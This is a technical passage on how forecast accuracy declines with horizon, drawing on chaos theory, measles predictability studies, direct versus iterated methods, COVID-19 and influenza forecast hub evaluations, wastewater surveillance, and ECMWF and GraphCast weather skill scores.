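The forecast is excellent for four steps and useless by the tenth. On average, a small error in this system doubles at every step. In general, a small initial error $\varepsilon$ grows to about $\varepsilon e^{\lambda T}$ after time $T$, where $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby paths separate. A positive exponent means chaos, and a negative one means that nearby paths converge. If $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of the system's full range, predictability is gone after roughly

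$$T_\lambda \approx \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\lambda}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\lambda = \ln 2$, this is ten steps, as in the table. Because of the logarithm, measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would add only 3.3 steps.

Errors can't keep growing exponentially, because two states of a system can't differ by more than its range allows. Lorenz (1982) describes the usual method for measuring error growth, which is to start a model from two similar states, treat one as the truth and track the root-mean-square difference between them. According to *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)* (2026), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz applied this idea to ten-day forecasts from ECMWF and fitted a quadratic curve relating the growth of error to its size, which many later researchers copied.

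*Forecast error growth* (2024) compares the main equations in this tradition. One by Dalcher and Kalnay from 1987 has the form

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = (\alpha v + s)\left(1 - \frac{v}{v_\infty}\right)$$

where $v$ measures the size of the error, $\alpha$ is the growth rate of small errors, $v_\infty$ is the level at which growth stops, and $s$ is the error that faults in the model add. Setting $s$ to zero gives an equation like Lorenz's. Removing the ceiling gives an earlier model by Leith, which works only at short range. If $s$ is positive, the error grows even when the forecast starts from a perfect description of the present.

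With $s = 0$, an initial error of 1% of the ceiling and a doubling time of two days, the error reaches 4% of the ceiling on day 4, 24% on day 10 and 91% on day 20. The curve is S-shaped, unlike the autoregressive curve, which is steepest at the start. Halving the initial error delays the whole curve by about two days.

That calculation assumes that errors of every size double at the same rate, but in the atmosphere small-scale errors grow much faster. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) contrasts early estimates of a five-day doubling time for large weather patterns with Lorenz's estimate of a few minutes for structures the size of thunderstorms. Each halving of the initial error therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving adds two days, the second one day, the third half a day, and so on, the total gain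 can never exceed four days. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) proposes this as the reason weather forecasts have a finite limit, which the theoretical studies it cites put at about 7 to 14 days.

### Can the decline reveal chaos?

In 1990, George Sugihara and Robert May proposed distinguishing chaos from noise by how correlation falls as the horizon lengthens. Their method needs only a record of the system's past, not equations for it. In May's account, the forecaster collects a library of past patterns, each a run of several successive values, such as eight monthly counts. To forecast $p$ months ahead, the forecaster finds the past patterns most similar to the latest one and averages the values that followed them $p$ months later, giving the closest matches more weight. After repeating this from many dates, the forecaster plots the correlation $r$ between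 forecasts and outcomes against $p$.

In a chaotic series, similar patterns soon diverge, so the correlation $r$ falls as the horizon $p$ increases. In a regular cycle with independent noise added, $r$ stays roughly flat, because the noise adds as much error to a forecast for next month as to one for next year.

Sugihara and May applied the method to monthly measles cases in New York City, and $r$ fell markedly with horizon, which they took as a sign of chaos. Their 1990 finding for chickenpox was different, and Okabe and Yamane (1998), in *The Theory of KM2O-Langevin Equations and Its Applications to Data Analysis (III)*, summarise it as a seasonal cycle with additive noise. Okabe and Yamane reached the same conclusions about both diseases with a different statistical method.

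For measles in England and Wales as a whole from 1948 to 1966, $r$ barely changed as the horizon lengthened, but for Birmingham alone it fell. May attributed the difference to aggregation. If each city has its own chaotic ups and downs, adding up cases from many cities averages these out and leaves only the shared cycle and some noise.

Critics pointed out that a falling correlation doesn't require chaos. The autoregressive series with $\phi = 0.9$ is stable, yet its correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.35 by a horizon of ten weeks. Tsonis and Elsner (1992), in *Nonlinear prediction as a way of distinguishing chaos from random fractal sequences*, raised the problem for autocorrelated noise and suggested examining how the error grows instead. Exponential growth gives a straight line when the logarithm of the error is plotted against the horizon, whereas a random walk gives one only when both axes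 are logarithmic. May acknowledged in the 1994 lecture that telling chaos from autocorrelated noise was still unresolved for short series.

In *Detecting nonlinearity and chaos in epidemic data*, Ellner, Gallant and Theiler (1993) identified the distinction between measurement error and dynamic noise as crucial. Measurement error affects only the record, while dynamic noise, such as unusual weather or a teachers' strike, changes transmission and therefore every later case count. The effects of dynamic noise accumulate, so it lowers long-range accuracy just as chaos does, and Sugihara and May's method generally can't distinguish dynamic noise from chaos.

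Ellner and colleagues instead fitted models that allow for dynamic noise and estimated Lyapunov exponents from them. Monthly measles data from four cities gave positive exponents at first, but all four became negative when they added the time of year to the models. Seasonal change had appeared as sensitivity to starting conditions in the original models. In quarterly data on four diseases, 21 of 22 exponents were negative, including all 12 for measles and all five for chickenpox. The exception was mumps in New York, at 0.01. But 10 of the 12 measles series showed significant nonlinearity, so a linear autoregression with a seasonal cycle doesn't fully describe measles either.

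In *Testing For Nonlinearity Using Redundancies*, Paluš (1994) reanalysed the New York measles data and called falling accuracy a necessary but not sufficient condition for chaos. Any nonlinear relation between values lasted less than a year. Beyond that, the data were compatible with a linear random process, and one year's measles level did not predict the next.

*Noise and Nonlinearity in Measles Epidemics* (Ellner, Bailey and colleagues, 1998) compared explanations of measles epidemics by how well they forecast. The study fitted models to the first half of the records for London and four US cities, then forecast the second half 1 to 24 months ahead. A standard epidemic model with no random disturbances to transmission had an average skill of 0.32 relative to forecasting the mean. A model that combined known facts about transmission with a flexible, noisy relation scored 0.61. The second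 model's overall dynamics were close to the border between stability and chaos, with short chaotic periods alternating with stable ones.

*Persistent Chaos of Measles Epidemics in the Prevaccination United States* (Dalziel, Bjørnstad and colleagues, 2016) provides the most extensive evidence. They fitted the same type of model to 20 years of measles data from 40 US cities and 40 places in England and Wales. Most US cities had positive Lyapunov exponents, but every exponent for England and Wales was negative. They traced the difference to a longer summer period of low transmission in the United States, probably caused by school holidays. In the US simulations, small changes in the initial number of susceptible people produced very different epidemics, which rules out accurate long-range forecasts. The simulations for England and Wales reproduced the record from a wide range of starting conditions.

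Sugihara and May may therefore have been right about New York, but chaos probably didn't cause the fall in correlation for Birmingham. Their plot shows how quickly a particular method loses accuracy, but the plot alone can't establish the cause. The cause matters because better starting data will extend the useful horizon if small errors in the starting point are growing, but will help much less if new disturbances keep arriving.

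### When conditions change

All these formulas assume that the rules of the system stay the same, and a longer horizon leaves more time for the rules to change. If the chance of an important change is 5% each week, the chance of at least one is 19% over four weeks and 34% over eight.

A new variant can be hard to notice in case counts when a forecast is made. Suppose a region has 1,000 cases a week, of which 10 are a new variant that doubles weekly while the other 990 stay constant. After four weeks there are 1,150 weekly cases, so a forecast of 1,000 is only 13% too low. After eight weeks there are 3,550, and the same forecast is 72% too low.

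Policy and behaviour cause a different problem, because people can react to the forecast. If a government closes schools after seeing a forecast of a surge, the surge may never come. The forecast then scores badly even if it correctly described what would have happened with the schools open. At longer horizons, people have more time to react.

Some changes are predictable if the forecaster knows what drives them. In England and Wales, measles epidemics followed a two-year cycle until 1967, then became more irregular as mass vaccination and a falling birth rate reduced the supply of susceptible children. *Algorithmic discovery of dynamic models from infectious disease data* notes that simple epidemic models can reproduce this shift. *Long-term dynamics of measles in London* matched nearly a century of epidemics by including changes in births, the 1918 influenza pandemic and the wartime evacuation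 of children. But its model used information about these events after they had happened, and a forecaster in 1935 could not have included the evacuation.

Predictability varies over time. *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks* measured how disordered weekly measles counts in Texas were in successive one-year windows. Some windows were almost as disordered as random noise, while others were closer to a regular cycle. A curve of accuracy against horizon estimated from a regular period may therefore be too optimistic for the next period.

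Recent counts that are later revised also cause larger errors at longer horizons when a model extrapolates their trend. Suppose true admissions are steady at 100 a week, but the latest count is only 90% complete. A persistence forecast is 90, which is 10% too low at every horizon. A model that extrapolates the apparent 10% fall forecasts 81 for the next week and 59 for four weeks ahead. Correcting the latest count for reporting delays before fitting the model can prevent much of this error.

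### Direct and iterated forecasts

There are two main ways to forecast several steps ahead. An iterated forecast uses a one-step model repeatedly, feeding each forecast back in as if it were data. A direct forecast uses a separate model for each horizon, fitted to the relation between values that far apart. If the one-step model is correct and its coefficients are known exactly, both methods give the same forecast, which is $\phi^h x_t$ for the autoregressive process.

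Iterated and direct forecasts differ when the model is wrong. Suppose an autoregressive series with $\phi = 0.9$ accounts for 70% of the variance of weekly counts, and reporting noise accounts for the rest. The noise lowers the correlation between successive weeks to $0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$. A forecaster who uses only the latest count would fit a coefficient of 0.63, and iterating it for four weeks gives $0.63^4 = 0.16$. But the true correlation between counts four weeks apart is $0.7 \times 0.9^4 = 0.46$. The iterated forecast loses most of the usable signal because its model has no separate term for noise and so represents it as real change that fades quickly. Its RMSE is $0.94s_o$, compared with $0.89s_o$ for the direct forecast.

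Direct forecasting also has drawbacks. Each horizon needs its own coefficients, and a short record contains little independent evidence for estimating them because consecutive pairs of values several weeks apart overlap. The separate models can also produce an implausible path, such as a jump between weeks three and four caused only by differences in fitting.

Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2004), in *A Comparison of Direct and Iterated Multistep AR Methods*, describe a choice between running a one-period model forward and using a model made for the horizon. In the published version (2006), they tested both on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. Iterated forecasts were usually more accurate, and their relative performance improved at longer horizons. They did particularly well when the models could include many past values. In the example with reporting noise, adding earlier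 counts would also help the iterated forecast, because averaging over several weeks separates the signal from the noise.

Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann found a similar pattern in theory and simulations (*Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*). Iterated forecasts did better with small samples and long horizons, where errors in estimating the coefficients matter most. Direct forecasts could do better when the model misrepresented how the series changes over time. An iterated model with several past values is therefore a sensible starting point for a new epidemic with a few months of data. With many seasons of data, a forecaster can test both methods from past forecast origins and choose separately for each horizon.

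## How infectious-disease forecasts lose accuracy with horizon

Since 2020, public forecasting hubs have collected millions of epidemic forecasts made before the outcomes were known. The accuracy of these forecasts falls with horizon at a rate that depends on what the teams were forecasting. Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths made four weeks ahead were often still more accurate than repeating the latest count, while forecasts of cases could lose that advantage after one or two weeks.

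### COVID-19 deaths in the United States

The study of 28 models by Cramer and colleagues, the source of the earlier relative WIS examples, also compares death forecasts by horizon. It ran from April 2020 to October 2021 and used persistence as the baseline.

| | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Average WIS of the baseline | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| Models with a lower average WIS | 11 | 19 |
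| Range of WIS among those models | 24.9–34.3 | 39.9–65.2 |

Across all teams, four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. The persistence baseline's weighted interval score (WIS) almost doubled between those horizons, as the formula for a random walk predicts. More models beat the baseline at four weeks than at one because its accuracy fell faster than theirs. The lowest WIS was 30% below the baseline's at one week and 43% below it at four.

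Some weeks were much worse than these averages. In its worst week at the four-week horizon, in late 2020, the hub's combined forecast had an average WIS of 111.7, and 15 of 26 models did better. In its worst week at the one-week horizon, in January 2021, its average WIS was 72.7. Even so, the combined forecast beat the baseline every week at the four-week horizon, while the baseline did better in three weeks at the one-week horizon.

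Of the few teams that forecast much further ahead, two made 20-week forecasts for all 50 states. Their average WIS at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times its one-week value, compared with 4.5 times for a random walk. The error showed no clear overall difference between horizons of eight and 20 weeks, so it seems to have levelled off, as it does when a series stays within limits. However, two teams are too few to establish how error changes with horizon.

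### Why missed rises cost so much

In the long-range death forecasts, every part of the WIS grew with horizon, but the penalty for forecasting too low grew most. Cramer and colleagues conclude that the models did not allow enough for the possibility of a rise.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Suppose a state has 100 deaths a week, and every four weeks the number either doubles or halves, with equal probability. A forecaster who always predicts 100 gives a correct median at every horizon.

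| Weeks ahead | Largest possible shortfall | Largest possible excess | Share of expected absolute error from forecasting too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 8 | 300 | 75 | 80% |
| 20 | 3,100 | 97 | 88% |

Deaths can't fall below zero, but they can multiply several times over. Even a forecaster with the right median would therefore incur most of the penalty when deaths rise, and this imbalance would grow with horizon. A large penalty for forecasting too low doesn't prove that the forecasts were biased downward.

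Coverage is better evidence that the models underestimated the risk. Most models' 95% intervals contained fewer than 95% of outcomes, and coverage stayed about the same or fell at longer horizons. The intervals widened, but not enough to correct the overconfidence already present at one week. During four selected waves, the models generally forecast too low when deaths were rising and too high when deaths were falling, and both bias and coverage were worse at four weeks than at one.

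The models had little information about waves that had not yet begun. Only seven of the 28 included an explicit assumption that social distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period. A model that extends the current trend can be nearly right one week ahead but miss a new wave two months ahead.

### COVID-19 cases in the United States

Cases were harder to forecast than deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead between July 2020 and December 2021. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states and territories on average across the four horizons. In the study of deaths, 18 of 28 models beat the baseline.

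WIS, calibration and coverage were all worse at four weeks than at one, but one-week forecasts also failed at important moments. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the 95% intervals of the hub's combined forecast contained fewer than half of the outcomes one week ahead. National forecasts made in January 2021 missed a steep fall in cases, and those made in December 2021 missed a steep rise. Both times, the 95% interval contained the reported number of cases only one week ahead.

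Forecasting was particularly difficult around turning points. Lopez and colleagues sorted weeks into rising, peak, falling and low phases, and found that forecasts of an increase were most common for peak weeks, when cases were about to stop rising. A forecaster who notices a peak late makes a small error one week ahead and a much larger one four weeks ahead, because the forecast keeps rising while cases fall.

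The baseline always predicts no change, which is wrong when cases are rising or falling. It still outperformed most models in those phases because its intervals were wide and theirs were too narrow. Some models could therefore have scored better with wider intervals, even with the same central forecasts.

One combined forecast, LNQ-ens1, did better than the hub's on most measures, and its 95% intervals contained the observed value at least 90% of the time. But its team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, so its record excludes some of the weeks that were hardest to forecast.

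### Cases and deaths in Germany and Poland

*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) is a smaller study that covers cases and deaths in the same places and weeks, so the two can be compared directly. The evaluation plan was registered before any forecasts were collected. Thirteen teams then made real-time forecasts for ten weeks, from 12 October to 19 December 2020. The table compares the average WIS of the median ensemble, which takes the median of the teams' forecasts at each quantile, with that of the baseline, again persistence.

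| Target | Ensemble, 1 week | Baseline, 1 week | Reduction | Ensemble, 2 weeks | Baseline, 2 weeks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, Germany | 8,094 | 12,998 | 38% | 25,017 | 25,543 | 2% |
| Cases, Poland | 8,862 | 18,119 | 51% | 24,620 | 35,107 | 30% |
| Deaths, Germany | 135 | 263 | 49% | 216 | 510 | 58% |
| Deaths, Poland | 148 | 275 | 46% | 289 | 529 | 45% |

For German cases, the ensemble's advantage almost disappeared at two weeks, and its median forecast had a larger mean absolute error than the baseline's (37,620 cases compared with 32,690). For deaths, the ensemble kept its advantage at two weeks in both countries. Several models, including the ensemble, still beat the baseline for deaths at three or even four weeks, but almost none beat it by a meaningful margin for cases beyond one or two weeks.

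The study period affected both results. In early November, Germany introduced a partial lockdown and changed its testing rules, and reported cases levelled off. Many models kept predicting growth, while the baseline always predicts a plateau, which is what happened for about half the study. German deaths rose fairly steadily, which made the baseline easy to beat. The study had only nine two-week forecasts per target, so the ranking could have been different in another autumn.

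The horizons were also shorter than their names suggest. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) explains that teams submitted on Mondays and the weeks ended on Saturdays, so forecasts "one to four weeks ahead" were for 5, 12, 19 and 26 days ahead. The second horizon was 2.4 times as long as the first, which makes the loss of accuracy between them look steeper than it would between true one-week and two-week horizons.

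That study compared computer models with people who drew their forecasts in a web application, over 21 weeks from October 2020. For cases two weeks ahead, the combined human forecast had a WIS 11% lower than an ensemble of the hub's other models. A model that assumed transmission would stay constant after the forecast date, and so extended the latest exponential trend, had a WIS 40% higher than the ensemble. People can account for a newly announced lockdown before it affects the data, which may explain some of the difference.

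For deaths, however, the human forecast did worse than the ensemble, with a WIS 26% higher. The evidence is limited, since a typical forecast combined the views of only six people. But it fits the idea that human judgement helps most when a trend is about to change, and that models help most when recent data are already a good guide to what will happen.

### The horizons that the US hub dropped

The US hub's main ensemble at first predicted cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead and hospital admissions up to 28 days ahead. In September 2021, the organisers removed case forecasts beyond one week and admission forecasts beyond 14 days because they were unreliable, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022). They kept death forecasts up to four weeks ahead.

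The organisers kept the longer horizons in a separate four-week ensemble so that evaluators could keep measuring them. The horizons included in another ensemble, made with the CDC, change regularly under rules that take recent performance into account.

Shortening the horizon did not make case forecasts reliable. On 22 December 2021, the CDC stopped publicising them. In the last ensemble forecasts it posted, as Omicron spread, reported cases fell outside the 95% intervals in most places at every horizon, including one week. A horizon limit based on average past accuracy can exclude forecasts that are usually poor, but forecasts within the limit can still fail when the epidemic changes suddenly.

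### Influenza admissions

The best results by horizon for the FluSight Forecast Hub come from *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* (Meyer, Lu and colleagues, 2025). In it, a modelling team calculated the RMSE of its own and other teams' median forecasts of weekly admissions. The table gives the RMSE for the hub's ensemble and for persistence on the same forecasts.

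| Horizon (weeks) | Persistence, 2022–23 | Ensemble, 2022–23 | Reduction | Persistence, 2023–24 | Ensemble, 2023–24 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 411 | 332 | 19% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 733 | 652 | 11% | 487 | 457 | 6% |
| 3 | 989 | 847 | 14% | 646 | 615 | 5% |
| 4 | 1,214 | 1,019 | 16% | 764 | 714 | 7% |

The table omits the first horizon in 2023–24 because the true value was already available when teams submitted their forecasts. Some teams reported that value instead of making a prediction, and the CDC left that horizon out of its ranking.

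In 2022–23, the error of the persistence forecast almost tripled between one and four weeks ahead, whereas in a random walk it would only double. Influenza admissions tend to rise or fall for many weeks at a time, so successive changes add up instead of partly cancelling out. The ensemble's error also tripled, so its advantage over persistence did not grow with horizon, unlike that of many models of US deaths.

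Some individual models kept much more of their accuracy. In 2023–24, UMass-flusion's RMSE was 34% to 36% below persistence's at each horizon from two to four weeks. Meyer and colleagues' ensemble improved on persistence by only 5% at two weeks but by 28% at four. They credit a training method that minimised the errors at all horizons together. Their improvement at four weeks had been 12% the previous season, but they had since changed their models and had more time to tune them, so comparing the two seasons doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

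A more controlled comparison shows how much a short record can harm forecasts at longer horizons. Consistent data on influenza admissions in every state covered only a few recent seasons, some distorted by the pandemic. Meyer and colleagues used doctor visits for influenza-like illness to estimate ten more seasons of admissions. They fitted the same type of autoregressive model with and without the estimated history. The table gives each version's RMSE in 2023–24 as a share of the RMSE of persistence.

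| Horizon (weeks) | With the estimated history | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2.02 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 2.40 |

With the longer history, the model stayed about 12% to 14% better than persistence at most horizons. Without it, the model was worse than persistence from the start and fell further behind each week. A likely reason is that errors in coefficients estimated from a short record compound in iterated forecasts. The estimated history tended to underestimate the peaks, but it still helped by supplying the usual shape of a season.

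### The influenza ensemble over three seasons

More recent evaluations cover the 2024–25 season but average over horizons. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts for the current week and the next three. For states and territories, the hub's ensemble had a lower WIS than the baseline in every season.

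| Season | WIS of the ensemble | WIS of the baseline | Reduction | Coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 62 | 85 | 27% | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 43 | 57 | 25% | 92% |
| 2024–25 | 75 | 125 | 40% | 91% |

The ensemble had its highest (worst) WIS in 2024–25, but also its largest advantage over the baseline. Admissions changed rapidly that winter and peaked twice, which is difficult for any model to forecast, but especially for the baseline, which always predicts no change.

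Frutos and colleagues also tested whether giving more weight to models with good recent scores would improve the ensemble. In each season at least one weighted ensemble did better than the unweighted one, but the best version changed from season to season. The weighted median based on the previous six weeks was better in the first two seasons and worse in the third. A model that has just done well during a steady rise may forecast the peak poorly, so the results don't yet give a reliable rule for choosing weights in advance.

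Forecasts from the same season show that extending a trend can produce large errors within three weeks. In *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, Redman and Mullany (2026) describe the real-time forecasts they submitted from a model that learns how admissions have moved in recent weeks and projects that movement forward. The model did well early in the season and during the decline, but it predicted far too many admissions around the peak, which exceeded 50,000 a week. Its national WIS for the season was 8,745, worse than the baseline's 7,210.

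Capping every forecast at the highest value from the previous two seasons would have lowered the average WIS to 6,276 by preventing a few enormous errors. But the 2024–25 peak was higher than that cap, so the capped forecasts would have ruled out the true peak, which is risky for a hospital planning its maximum capacity.

### Forecasts from wastewater

Virus levels in wastewater can show a change in infections before hospitals see it, but forecasts of those levels also become less accurate as the horizon lengthens, and the best method may change. In *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data*, Alhassan, Karami and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on data for the whole US and four of its regions. In each of 133 weeks from March 2022 to September 2024, they fitted every model to the latest ten weeks of data and forecast the next four weeks.

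Autoregressive models and smooth curves did best one to two weeks ahead in most regions. At three to four weeks, the best results came from an ensemble of models that describe an epidemic as one or two overlapping waves, particularly for the whole country, the Midwest and the West. Each wave follows the equation

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = r\,C^{p}\left(1 - \frac{C}{K}\right)$$

where $C$ is the wave's contribution to the virus level, $r$ is its growth rate, $p$ controls how close the growth is to exponential, and $K$ is a ceiling. Growth slows as $C$ approaches $K$. Over one or two weeks the ceiling makes little difference, and a model that follows the latest movement closely can do better. Further ahead, the ceiling prevents the runaway growth that spoiled many case forecasts. This is a plausible explanation for the change in ranking, although the comparison doesn't test it directly.

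The forecasts predict a standardised index of virus levels in wastewater, not the number of patients. Alhassan and colleagues cite evidence that wastewater levels lead hospital admissions by 2 to 12 days. A perfect two-week wastewater forecast could therefore give 16 to 26 days' notice of a change in admissions, but only if the relation between wastewater levels and admissions stayed stable. That relation varies between places and variants.

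The study also used a single October 2024 data release for all its forecast origins. A forecaster working in 2022 would have had only the figures published by then, without any later revisions. Real-time accuracy could therefore have been lower, especially for methods that rely heavily on the last few data points.

### Are some seasons harder to forecast?

Some of the variation between seasons may come from the data themselves. The forecastability score that White and León used treats a series as a mixture of waves of different frequencies. If $f(\omega)$ is the share of the variation at frequency $\omega$, scaled so that the shares integrate to 1, the score is

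$$\Omega = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln 2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} f(\omega)\,\ln f(\omega)\,d\omega$$

Noise spreads its variation evenly over all frequencies, which makes the integral $-\ln 2\pi$ and the score zero. A regular seasonal cycle concentrates its variation at a few frequencies and scores higher.

For influenza admissions in California, the score ranged from 19.5% in 2021–22 to 41.6% in 2017–18. Seasons with higher peaks usually had higher scores, but the two seasons around the 2009 influenza pandemic had lower scores than expected for their size. A large epidemic can therefore be easier to forecast in relative terms, even though its errors are larger in numbers of patients.

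According to AMJ's *Which Disease Seasons Are Hardest to Forecast?*, a news report on the paper, the relative error of the hubs' ensembles was about 0.46% to 0.86% lower for each additional percentage point of forecastability. At that rate, a forecastability score 20 points higher would correspond to an error 9% to 16% lower. That difference is small compared with the 76% increase in error between one-week and four-week forecasts of US deaths, though the two figures come from different targets and scores. The baseline showed no link between forecastability and error, and influenza in 2022–23 was an exception even for the ensemble.

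The forecastability score can't show how accuracy falls with horizon, because its formula doesn't include horizon. White and León averaged the forecast errors over horizons of one to four weeks before relating them to the score. They also calculated the score from whole seasons, so a health department could not have used it in October to decide how much to trust forecasts for that winter.

An older measure has a similar limitation. *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks* measured how ordered weekly counts were for nine diseases, including dengue, influenza and measles, in windows of 10 to 100 weeks. Predictability changed with window length at a different rate for each disease. But a longer window means more past data, not a more distant target, so these results don't show how far ahead dengue or measles can be usefully forecast.

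### Why deaths hold up longer than cases

In Germany and Poland, the persistence baseline lost accuracy at almost the same rate for cases and deaths. Its WIS grew by a factor of 1.9 to 2.0 between one and two weeks ahead for all four targets. Over the same interval, the ensemble's WIS grew by a factor of 3.1 for German cases and 2.8 for Polish cases, but only 1.6 for German deaths and 2.0 for Polish deaths. The difference between cases and deaths therefore seems to come more from how much information the models had about future values than from how quickly the series changed.

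Most people who will die of COVID-19 in the next two weeks are already infected, and many are already in the case counts. Suppose 1% of people with reported cases die, each exactly two weeks after the report. If there were 10,000 cases last week and 14,000 this week, there will be 100 deaths next week and 140 the week after. Deaths in the third week depend on cases that nobody has reported yet.

With a two-week delay, a four-week forecast of deaths is therefore effectively a two-week forecast of cases. In the earlier example, where the epidemic grew at a constant but uncertain rate, the 95% range extended by a factor of 2.2 in each direction at four weeks and 1.5 at two weeks. Hospital admissions also lag behind infections, but usually by less than deaths do. These lags are consistent with the US hub's decision to keep horizons of one week for cases, two for admissions and four for deaths.

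The advantage depends on a stable relation between cases and deaths. In Germany in late 2020, cases levelled off overall but kept rising among the oldest people, who were most likely to die. Most models did not account for age, and they forecast too few deaths. A new treatment, a vaccine or a change in testing could cause the same kind of error.

Staying accurate at longer horizons also doesn't make death forecasts more useful for every decision. Lopez and colleagues point out that deaths are a lagging indicator, so by the time the infections behind next month's deaths appear in case counts, it is too late to prevent those infections. Case forecasts could give more time to act, but no earlier signal predicts cases as reliably as cases predict deaths.

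### What the scores can't compare

Published scores can rarely be used to rank diseases by how fast their forecasts get worse, because the WIS grows with the size of the counts. Relative WIS depends on how well the baseline performed, as it did during Germany's plateau.

Dividing the error at four weeks by the error at one week can also mislead, since a high ratio may simply mean that the model is very accurate at short range. Suppose two models both have an error of 100 at four weeks, but at one week the first has an error of 25 and the second has an error of 50. The first model's error grows fourfold while the second's only doubles, even though the first is more accurate at one week and equally accurate at four.

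Evaluations of the same forecasts can report different scores. For the 2024–25 influenza season, Frutos and colleagues give the FluSight baseline a national WIS of 5,025, while Redman and Mullany give it 7,210. The first figure includes forecasts for the current week, which are usually easier, while the second covers only one to three weeks ahead. The two studies also start at different points in the season. Anyone who compared a model's score from one study with the baseline's score from the other could wrongly conclude that the model beats the baseline, or that it does worse.

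Coverage also varies between evaluations. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports that the FluSight ensemble's 90% intervals contained 76% of outcomes in 2024–25. Frutos and colleagues found that its 95% intervals contained 91% of outcomes for states and territories. The five-point difference in interval level is unlikely to explain the whole 15-point gap in coverage. The weeks, places and data versions used can all affect coverage, so a fair comparison between diseases or horizons needs to choose them by the same rules.

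## How weather, economic and other forecasts lose accuracy with horizon

Weather forecasts stay accurate for several days and then get worse quickly. Economic forecasts lose most of their information within the first few quarters. Published evaluations show both patterns, although they rarely use the same score or baseline.

### Upper-air weather forecasts

Weather centres usually judge global models by their forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa surface, about 5.5 km up, where air pressure is roughly half its sea-level value. The pattern of heights there steers the weather below. ECMWF makes a control forecast from its best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and an ensemble of forecasts from slightly altered starting points. According to ECMWF's user guide, the anomaly correlation typically falls to 0.6 around day 8 or 9 for the control and around day 10 for the ensemble average.

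Weather forecasts have little skill left by day 15. *Skill Scores Forecast Models Including AIGS and Graph Cast*, from the commercial forecaster Climate Impact Company, compared models over about 60 days up to late February 2025. At day 15, the anomaly correlation was about 0.40 for the ECMWF ensemble and just above 0.20 for GFS, the main US physics-based model. Because the sample covers only two months, the gap between the models is less certain than the finding that both scored low.

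RMSE shows the shape of the decline more clearly. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts for all of 2020. The table gives the forecasts' global RMSE for the 500 hPa height, converted to metres and rounded. GraphCast is Google DeepMind's AI model.

| Days ahead | ECMWF single forecast | ECMWF ensemble mean | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
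| 5 | 31 | 28 | 28 |
| 7 | 53 | 45 | 48 |
| 10 | 82 | 63 | 75 |

The single forecast's error grows by about 5 m a day between days 1 and 3 and by about 11 m a day between days 5 and 7, after which its growth slows slightly. This is the S-shaped curve expected when small errors in the starting point grow until they approach a maximum.

*Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the six-day forecast had its lowest annual average RMSE yet in both hemispheres in the year to July 2025. It compares the forecast with persistence, which assumes the weather stays the same, to check whether the weather had simply become easier to forecast. Persistence also improved in the southern hemisphere, so easier weather probably contributed to the gain there. The northern hemisphere's improvement is more convincing because persistence got worse.

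ECMWF's winter temperature forecasts for weeks three and four have recently gained a clear advantage over persistence, but Haiden and colleagues attribute much of this to persistence performing poorly. Recent northern winters lacked the long-lasting high-pressure systems that make one fortnight resemble the next.

The accuracy of near-surface forecasts depends heavily on location. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) compares five-day temperature forecasts for two regions in 2025.

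| Region | Anomaly correlation | RMSE (°C) | SD of observed anomalies (°C) | SD of forecast anomalies (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Midwest | 0.88 | 2.74 | 5.89 | 5.72 |
| Siberia | 0.76 | 4.74 | 7.07 | 6.55 |

Siberian temperatures vary only 20% more than those in the Midwest, but the forecast error there is about 70% larger. A single global curve of accuracy against lead time would hide that difference. Some Siberian errors are very large, especially in winter, and the forecasts tend to be too warm during cold spells.

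### Where the 0.6 threshold comes from

In ECMWF's guide, 0.6 is the point below which the predicted positions of large weather systems stop being useful to forecasters. Meteorologists usually trace the number to work at ECMWF by Hollingsworth and colleagues (1980), who found that it roughly matched forecasters' judgement of when a chart was no longer useful. The threshold is a convention based on experience rather than a mathematical result.

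A correlation of 0.6 is a reasonable threshold for a single forecast. In a season close to normal, unbiased forecasts that vary as much as the observations need a correlation above 0.5 to beat climatology, the long-run average. At 0.6, their skill is 0.2 and their RMSE is 89% of climatology's.

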